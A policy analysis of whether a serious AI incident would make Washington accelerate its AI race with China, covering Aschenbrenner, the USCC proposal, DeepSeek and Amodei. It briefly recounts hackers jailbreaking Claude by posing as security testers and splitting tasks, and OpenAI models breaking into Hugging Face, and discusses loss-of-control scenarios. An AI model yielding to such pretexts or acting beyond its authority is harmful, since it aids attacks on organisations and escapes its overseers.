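# Would an AI incident push the United States to race harder against China?

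## Aschenbrenner's argument that safety depends on a long lead over China

American national-security writers often treat artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest with China. Some of them also think that advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous, and argue that a careful democracy should build it first because somebody will build it anyway. A government that accepts this argument could respond to a serious AI accident by speeding up, rather than becoming more cautious as most people would expect. It could take the accident as proof of how powerful the technology is, and hurry to build it before China does.

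Race framing means treating AI development as a contest that the United States must win, and judging each policy by its effect on the American lead. The lead is the number of months or years a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, and then superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by accident, by acting against its instructions, or through misuse. A warning shot is an incident that alarms people without being catastrophic, and so could change policy in time.

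Acceleration after an incident means a policy change that speeds up AI development, such as more public money or computing power, fewer rules, or a government project. A slowdown delays development or release through a pause, a license requirement or a power to stop a model. Guardrails are safety rules such as testing, incident reporting or liability, and they may leave the pace unchanged. For example, requiring companies to report accidents within a few days does not delay training, but requiring six months of tests before release does delay the release. A government can also adopt guardrails while accelerating, so new safety rules after an incident do not by themselves show that it slowed development.

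### The essay and its author

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024, makes the fullest case for racing on safety grounds. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) traces his career. A German who entered Columbia at 15 and graduated at 19, he worked for the charitable arm of FTX until the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. In 2023 he joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was a memo warning that the company could not stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and OpenAI denies this. Much of his essay's argument depends on the threat of theft by China.

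Alongside the essay he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which bets on companies that stand to gain from AI. The fund grew to more than $20 billion, then hit a liquidity crisis in July 2026 and sold most of its publicly traded holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. In November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, it managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, with an estimated $5 billion of that in the AI company Anthropic. Aschenbrenner therefore profits if AI development goes fast, which is a reason to check his premises but does not make them false. A former colleague also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was already presenting the essay's themes at an OpenAI staff meeting.

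### From military advantage to a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner starts from military power. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the one the American-led coalition held in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Because research would run so much faster, he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap of that size. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors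 for every incoming missile. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and the rest depends on it.

He then argued that China could get there too, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he put Huawei's version at only two to three times worse for the money. He expected electric power to limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought America's real advantage was its algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but that the labs guarded them so badly that China could steal them. Aschenbrenner praised the existing US export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, but he did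 not think they were enough.

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty with China to slow AI development because breaking out of it would be too easy. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained almost nothing. An agreement to hold no warheads would be fragile because the first cheat would have overwhelming power. He thinks an AI treaty would be fragile in the same way. If a lead of a few months decides everything, either country would benefit immediately from a secret crash program, and each knows that the other knows this.

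That leaves a lead held by democracies. Aschenbrenner writes that developers may need to stop at some critical moment, for instance for six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Or they may need to move much of their computing power from making models more capable to making them controllable. A country with a long lead has time to do either. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it can also offer China a deal in which the United States promises not to interfere and shares the peaceful benefits of AI, and China accepts nonproliferation and safety rules.

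### How much delay a lead can pay for

The safety argument depends on how much of the lead remains after a delay. That is the original lead minus the leader's delay, plus any time the rival happens to lose over the same period. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of two years, which he calls healthy, with one of two months. If the leader delays for six months and the rival loses no time, a two-year lead shrinks to 18 months, which is still comfortable, but a two-month lead becomes a four-month deficit.

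The present gap is much nearer to his bad case. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a Chinese model had taken more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. A six-month delay would turn that three-month lead into a deficit of about three months. The gap also depends on release dates. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model is released.

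Other estimates are somewhat longer. Volz and Metz (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026) reported in the New York Times that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. Ahmed (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models, regardless of country, trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete.

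| Lead | Source | Left after a six-month delay | Left if the rival also loses three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Aschenbrenner's healthy lead | 18 | 21 |
| up to 9 months | Ahmed | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | Volz and Metz | 0 | 3 |
| 3 months | Raschka | −3 | 0 |
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner's tight race | −4 | −1 |

None of these numbers exactly measures L in the formula. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the American lead inside the labs could be longer than three months. He also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are not public, so the lead could instead be shorter. And test scores measure finished models, while a race through an intelligence explosion would depend heavily on computing power, where Volz and Metz see an undeniable American advantage.

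A follower that learns by copying slows down when the leader stops releasing things to copy. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on such copying, an American pause would slow China as well, and a short lead would allow a longer pause than Aschenbrenner's subtraction suggests. But if China can steal a finished model from an American server, the United States has no lead to use for safety work, which is why Aschenbrenner treats laboratory security as the most urgent task.

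The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety, and two American precedents suggest it might not. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s the United States raced to close a "missile gap" that did not exist. Officials who have justified a program for years by the danger of falling behind may find it hard to announce that they are far enough ahead to stop for six months.

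### What he expected an incident to do

In *IV. The Project*, the essay's chapter on government, Aschenbrenner predicts how Washington would come to share his view. AI keeps improving in large jumps until the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. These convince people that AI is a decisive military technology. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2027 or 2028, one is under way. The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He also allows for looser arrangements, in which the labs would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He names the discovery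 that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs as another likely trigger.

The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is that he expects officials who see an AI break into critical systems by itself to think only of getting such a powerful weapon before the enemy does. The break-in would be equally good evidence that the AI's makers cannot control it, and officials may respond to that by wanting fewer such systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, an incident close enough to his second example to test his forecast.

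Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government project will happen, but most of the chapter argues that it should. He thinks that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also thinks ordinary regulation, such as evaluations and safety standards, would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. These are reasons to want a government project, but they are little evidence of whether Congress will set one up. A reader can accept the forecast and still dread the result, as Aschenbrenner partly does, since he expects the government to be late and clumsy and admits that he is not confident of its competence.

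He bases the forecast on two precedents, one of which is Covid. In late February 2020 hardly any American official took the disease seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. This is decent evidence that Washington can go from neglect to extraordinary measures in a month, but poor evidence about whether it would speed up AI development or slow it down, because the measures he describes were meant to stop the thing that frightened people. The government did speed up vaccines, but they were also meant to stop the disease. An AI policy modeled on the spring of 2020 would look more like a slowdown, perhaps with a burst of spending on defenses.

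The atomic bomb fits the direction of Aschenbrenner's forecast better, because officials did launch a crash program once they believed in a decisive weapon that an enemy might also build. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 produced a committee and, after months of waiting, $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Officials were convinced by a growing body of scientific results in the middle of a world war, not by a nuclear accident. Neither precedent shows an accident with a technology leading a government to develop it faster, which Aschenbrenner's forecast about incidents requires.

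### Should near-equals race?

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the inference that the United States should race harder because China is close. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 against an opponent at mile 0 should probably run, but two runners who both start at mile 0 should call off the race if they can.

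Suppose winning the race is worth W, losing is worth −X, and cancelling the race is worth zero. A runner whose chance of winning is p gains from running only if pW is greater than (1 − p)X. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. A large head start raises p above that threshold, but an even start leaves it far below.

Goldstein and Salib raise an objection to their own argument. An AI race may have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the one before. For example, a 5% better AI might bring a 5% gain, and a 10% better one a 20% gain. The side that is ahead would then have good reason to keep racing. They reply that when the two sides are nearly equal, they are still at the stage where extra investment brings little gain and the opponent can match it.

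Aschenbrenner could use that concession, since he thinks the United States is ahead and wants it further ahead, but it helps him less as Chinese models close the gap. His stronger answer would be that nobody can call off the race. Goldstein and Salib agree that a country with no third option should race as hard as possible, so the dispute is over whether a truce would hold. They propose a joint frontier laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal shares in profit and control. Each government would need to be confident only that no secret project had overtaken it, and they expect such a project to be too large to hide. Aschenbrenner would see this as just the kind of agreement that a country could break out of by cheating. Goldstein and Salib cite the New START treaty on nuclear weapons as a precedent. It did let the United States and Russia check each other's arsenals,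 but they acknowledge that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act to survive. But they argue that these premises, which motivate the race, also make racing self-defeating.

The first problem with this argument is the risk of war. If an American project would soon neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centers before the work was finished. It would hold back only if it didn't understand the threat, couldn't see it coming, or thought it could still win. But a China that didn't understand the threat would not be racing, a project of this size is hard to hide, and a China that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave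 no safety margin. This directly weakens the case for a two-year lead, because a longer lead gives American engineers more time but also gives Beijing more reason to strike. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and he wants the government to guard the data centers. Yet he would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain, when China would be most desperate.

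Gaining a decisive advantage also raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so a decisive gap probably requires capabilities to rise very fast, which leaves the least time to work out how to control them. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if it obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which conflicts with the project's aim of protecting democracy. Aschenbrenner responds that constitutional government has long kept generals in check and that he trusts it more than he trusts chief executives. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, but that is a weak safeguard against people with that much power.

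Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Their table of example payoffs prints the pairs in an order that does not fit this definition of a trust dilemma. With the order reversed, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even quite unreliable inspections would be enough.

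But a score of 0 for the state left behind is hard to reconcile with the premise that superintelligence is a decisive weapon. Such a weapon would put that state at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman rank among the worst outcomes a state can face. If that outcome scores −100, q has to exceed about 93%. The threshold comes back down if a race is likely to end in war or loss of control, because racing then also scores much lower. The dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics is largely about these numbers, which nobody knows.

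Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to use satellites to spot the enormous data centers that superintelligence would need, along with whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips. They admit that inspection gets harder if developers can spread training over many sites or need less computing power. Satellites also cannot show what companies train inside the data centers, which matters because Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to grow out of the commercial labs.

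### A forecast that helps itself come true

Goldman found people who agree with much of the essay but object to its author "stoking the U.S.-China race". Some critics in the AI safety field dispute his claim that he is only describing what he expects to happen. A project on the scale he predicts would happen only if officials came to see AI as a matter of national survival, and he wrote for readers who could bring that about. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman he had felt that someone in national security would read the essay and decide that it called for action. Chinese officials can read it too, and Katzke and Futerman point out that Americans who openly call for military superiority through AI give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

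The charge is plausible but easy to overstate. The export controls were in place before Aschenbrenner published, so Washington was already competing with China over AI. He gave people who worry about the dangers of AI a reason to want the race too. Five months after the essay appeared, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first.

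## The Manhattan Project proposal, and two shocks that came from China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which made that recommendation, can only advise Congress. Congress set it up in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects American national security, and to suggest laws. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, and all 12 voted for the 2024 report.

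The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for military orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so the program could get scarce chips ahead of commercial customers.

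The recommendation names no budget, lead agency or deadline. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would be done through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite the name, this is closer to the looser arrangement Aschenbrenner allowed for, in which the labs would be Pentagon contractors, than to a single secure site.

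The commissioners also left unclear what the program would have to build. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description fits how most people use the term AGI, while the second is closer to superintelligence.

### Why the commissioners wanted to be first

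Their main reason was first-mover advantage. In the chapter on emerging technologies, they argued that the country that leads in such a technology will tip the balance of power and gain the economic benefits for decades. At the hearing that launched the report, Kuiken said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2024). Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. At the time, Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

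The commission found that the United States was ahead of China in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and it described China's results as mixed. It still urged the United States to move faster, on the theory that a country that reached AGI second would never catch up.

Neither the recommendation nor the summary findings on AI mention that developers might lose control of what they build. When Axios asked about this directly in February 2025, Kuiken said he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that the country would have to confront risks along the way. His answer addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anybody could control it. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said the Trump administration was not completely opposed to regulation, and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

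Unlike Aschenbrenner, the commissioners did not propose using any of the lead for safety work. If US officials accepted the commissioners' argument, an accident would give them little reason to slow down, because it would not contradict any of the argument's premises.

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the evidence on the day the report came out. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them in the passages recommending that America race to build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. He compared the claim to the missile gap. Helberg did not answer his request for comment.

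Some readers who shared Lovely's alarm thought he had overstated his case. One objected that the 2017 Chinese plan Lovely cited was poor evidence of what Beijing privately wanted in 2024, and that commissioners can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese AGI race was fairly good evidence against one. This is somewhat persuasive, but a commission that works mostly from hearings and open sources could easily miss a secret program.

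Kuiken's defense was that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them. This may be prudent, but it makes the case for racing very hard to refute, because a Chinese breakthrough would confirm it and the lack of one would only mean that the surprise had not come yet.

### What Congress and the White House did instead

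Congress did not take up the proposal. Axios reported in early 2025 that Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill. It took a much smaller step in December 2025, when it passed a defense authorization act requiring the Pentagon to form a steering committee on future AI systems, including AGI. The committee would consider how to evaluate, adopt and govern them.

None of the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly repeats the call for an AGI program, though one on advanced technology competition is classified. On AI, the commissioners wanted tracking technology in advanced chips and a rule that Chinese customers could rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them. The crash program they proposed that year was for quantum computing, with a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. They wrote that they were presuming China was racing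 in quantum computing and probably hiding its best work. They had used the same reasoning for AGI without calling it a presumption.

By 2026 they saw the contest differently. In March, USCC's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) traced China's advantage to freely available models and the data its factories produce when using those models. Limits on training chips might not stop that kind of advantage. In an August interview relayed by 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The annual report followed in November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists two AI proposals from it: independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China do not take capacity America needs. The list does not include an AGI project.

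The White House meanwhile produced two plans that sound like the commission's proposal. The administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for global dominance. But as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains, administration officials disagreed about whether AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country can win that race by selling more chips and software than its rival, without building AGI.

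President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to speed up research. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The order depended on money that Congress had not yet appropriated.

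| | Commission's proposal (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI before China | Worldwide use of American AI | Faster scientific discovery |
| Builder | Companies on federal contracts | Companies, with fewer rules | Energy Department laboratories, with companies |
| Main tools | Multiyear contracts, DX rating | Deregulation, faster permits, exports, government purchases | Federal data, supercomputers, automated laboratories |
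| Provision for AI's dangers | None | Tests of frontier models for security risks, research on controlling AI | Security rules for data and models |

Both White House plans count as acceleration. The Action Plan also includes safeguards, mostly testing and research that would not delay a release. The Genesis Mission shows that a president can use the Manhattan Project's name for something much smaller than the project Aschenbrenner forecast.

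### DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and Trump described the model as a wake-up call for American industry.

Trump had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which among other things made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own.

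Most of the acceleration that followed R1 was already under way before the stock market fell, so the dates do not suggest that the shock changed the policy. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, before Washington had noticed it. On January 21 he hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, and on January 23 he gave his advisers 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan. R1 may well have strengthened the Action Plan's support for American open-weight models, since it showed how fast a free Chinese one could spread.

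Schriver drew a different lesson from the same event. He told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then reversed the decision in July. Congress later barred DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. The ban protects American data from a Chinese product but does not address the safety of AI in general, so it is not a guardrail in the sense used here.

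Washington pushed for faster AI development after DeepSeek without adding guardrails, but the shock mainly gave an argument to people who already wanted acceleration. It is also an imperfect test of how Washington would treat an accident, since R1 harmed nobody. R1 was alarming only because it was Chinese and good, so race framing should have turned it into a reason to hurry more easily than it would other events.

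### Chinese hackers using an American model

The second shock did involve harm. On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

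People can use an event like this to support almost any policy. Those who want to race can cite it as a Chinese attack on the United States. It also supports the case for rules on American companies, because the attackers used an American product whose safeguards had failed. Anthropic argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, which is a reason to keep building them.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for making AI regulation an urgent national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, was the company's witness at the hearing on December 17,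 which produced no new law.

The White House announced no policy in response. Its large AI decisions over the next month concerned other matters, and two of them were odd choices for a government alarmed about Chinese hackers or about AI. On December 8 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. On December 11 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that America was in a race with its adversaries. Trump also launched the Genesis Mission in these weeks, but he did not cite the attack as a reason for it, and a program of that size takes longer than eleven days to prepare.

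The espionage report led to a hearing but not to acceleration or guardrails, perhaps partly because the damage was small and mostly secret. This still fits poorly with a simple version of the race theory, because even an attack by China using American AI did not stop the US government from selling China better chips.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's published plans give little support to the commission's assumption that China has the same goal. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industries, and Transformer found no mention in it of AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring development paths for general AI, which is cautious wording for a national priority. The Chinese term for general AI is also looser than the English one and can simply mean AI with many uses. China's top economic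 planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

Plans may not reveal intentions, so spending is better evidence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state AGI effort. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that does say it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan, who wrote it, naming efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines. These priorities are partly a response to China's shortage of advanced chips, and they could change if it got more.

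American companies have their own reasons to describe the race with China as close. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. Sam Altman told intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had an AGI Manhattan Project, and one official later concluded this was a sales pitch for government funding.

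Invoking China does not guarantee success in Washington, despite a claim by Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, reported by Transformer, that one can "attach the word China to anything" there and get it done. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill, although supporters had presented the ban as necessary to beat China. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. Nvidia cites the race with China to argue for selling it chips, while Anthropic cites the same race to argue against the sales.

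Safety can also be an argument for racing. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was any country but the United States setting the global standard. On this view, any safety problem is a reason for the United States to be ahead.

The rivalry is still real. A joint report by the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and a fellow chairman (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) described Chinese open-weight models as already common across the American economy, and as a deliberate, state-backed effort to make other countries dependent on them. The chairmen want an American alternative, which would mean some acceleration. They also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American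 models, in which case an American pause would slow China too. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had accused Beijing of using smuggling and fraud to gain control of the whole chain from chips to applications.

These committees exist partly to find threats from China, and a country can want independence in chips without wanting to reach AGI first. Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when China proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to a USCC bulletin. If the Chinese government thought of AI only as a kind of electricity, it would have less reason to keep its best models at home. It may be copying America's use of export controls as a bargaining tool, or it may have started to see the most advanced models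 as strategic assets, which the commission said two years earlier that it already did.

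## Amodei's coalition of democracies that stays ahead

Dario Amodei also wants democracies to build advanced AI before China does, but he wants a coalition of countries to hold the lead and private companies to build the AI. He proposes this in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay from October 2024 about the good AI could do. He calls the plan an "entente strategy" and credits the name and the rough idea to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American think tank.

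Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he doesn't expect it to favor peace or democracy in the same way. AI helps whoever uses it, and it is very effective for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. He prefers this term to AGI and uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies.

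The coalition would gain its advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" program of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

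Aschenbrenner wants a government project, partly because he thinks no chief executive should command such a weapon. Amodei, who is chief executive of an AI company, asks for close cooperation between companies and governments. They also differed at first on the purpose of a lead over China. Aschenbrenner wanted it for military strength and for time to make AI controllable. Amodei's 2024 proposal was only about letting democracies set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and he added the safety argument later.

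Amodei's offer to China is less attractive than Aschenbrenner's, which would include a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei expects democracies to win an "information war" by getting uncensored AI to people in autocracies, and he imagines every dissident with an AI adviser better than the organizers who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In return for medicine and economic growth, Chinese leaders would have to accept a tool that dissidents could use to remove them from power.

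### Why chips matter so much to the plan

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that export controls mattered more after DeepSeek's R1, although some people had concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was unsurprising. Companies spend such savings on training smarter models, so the best models keep getting more expensive. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

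DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide purchases of that size but not purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion. If China got its millions of chips anyway, he thought the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses of AI. If China didn't get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. The United States and its allies might then make a temporary lead last, because AI can help build better AI. He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical or economic benefits of AI.

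The lead has not obviously grown since then. Amodei judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and Raschka later put the gap at about three months, though by a different measure. Washington never applied the policy as strictly as Amodei wanted. He wanted it to ban the H20, and Trump later allowed sales of the H200. The small gap could mean that the controls were too loose, or that chips matter less than Amodei believes.

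### What the coalition should do after an incident

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that a lead over autocracies could help democracies develop AI more safely. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. But he saw room for a "slight moderation" in pace if democracies denied autocracies chips for a few years. This would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully while still comfortably beating the autocracies.

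Amodei did not predict how governments would react to an incident, but his strategy fairly clearly implies that the United States should avoid a long halt in development. If an AI escaped its developer's control in an American laboratory and officials halted development for six months, China would take the lead, unless export controls had lengthened the American lead well beyond its present few months. Amodei regards a Chinese lead as one of the worst possible outcomes. An official who followed his reasoning would therefore look for measures that take little time, such as incident reporting and better security.

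The official could also tighten export controls. This would lengthen the lead by holding China back without changing the American pace, so it is neither acceleration nor a slowdown as this report uses the terms. Tighter controls would do little in the first months after an accident, though, because China would keep the chips it already had. The strategy therefore gives Washington a reason to tighten them before an accident happens.

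Amodei can favor both safety rules at home and pressure on China because export controls on chips are supposed to make up for some of the lead that the United States loses by developing AI carefully. An American company that slows down alone still loses customers to its domestic rivals, so he wants legal rules that apply to all of them.

The plan can go wrong if Washington adopts only its safety rules or only its export controls. Safety rules alone could use up a short lead, while export controls would provide extra time that nobody used for safety. In January 2026 Amodei complained that policymakers had largely rejected both. He dismissed David Sacks's view that America wins by spreading its technology around the world, and compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. The extra time from export controls would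 also be limited, because he expected China to make its own advanced chips after several years.

### From disclosure to blocking models

At that point Amodei wanted fairly light rules for American companies. He supported laws in California and New York that require large developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He thought stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence of danger, but "truly strong evidence" should lead to proportionately strong rules. An incident could supply that evidence. Amodei would therefore want officials to learn from an accident that AI is hard to control, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to learn that it is a decisive weapon.

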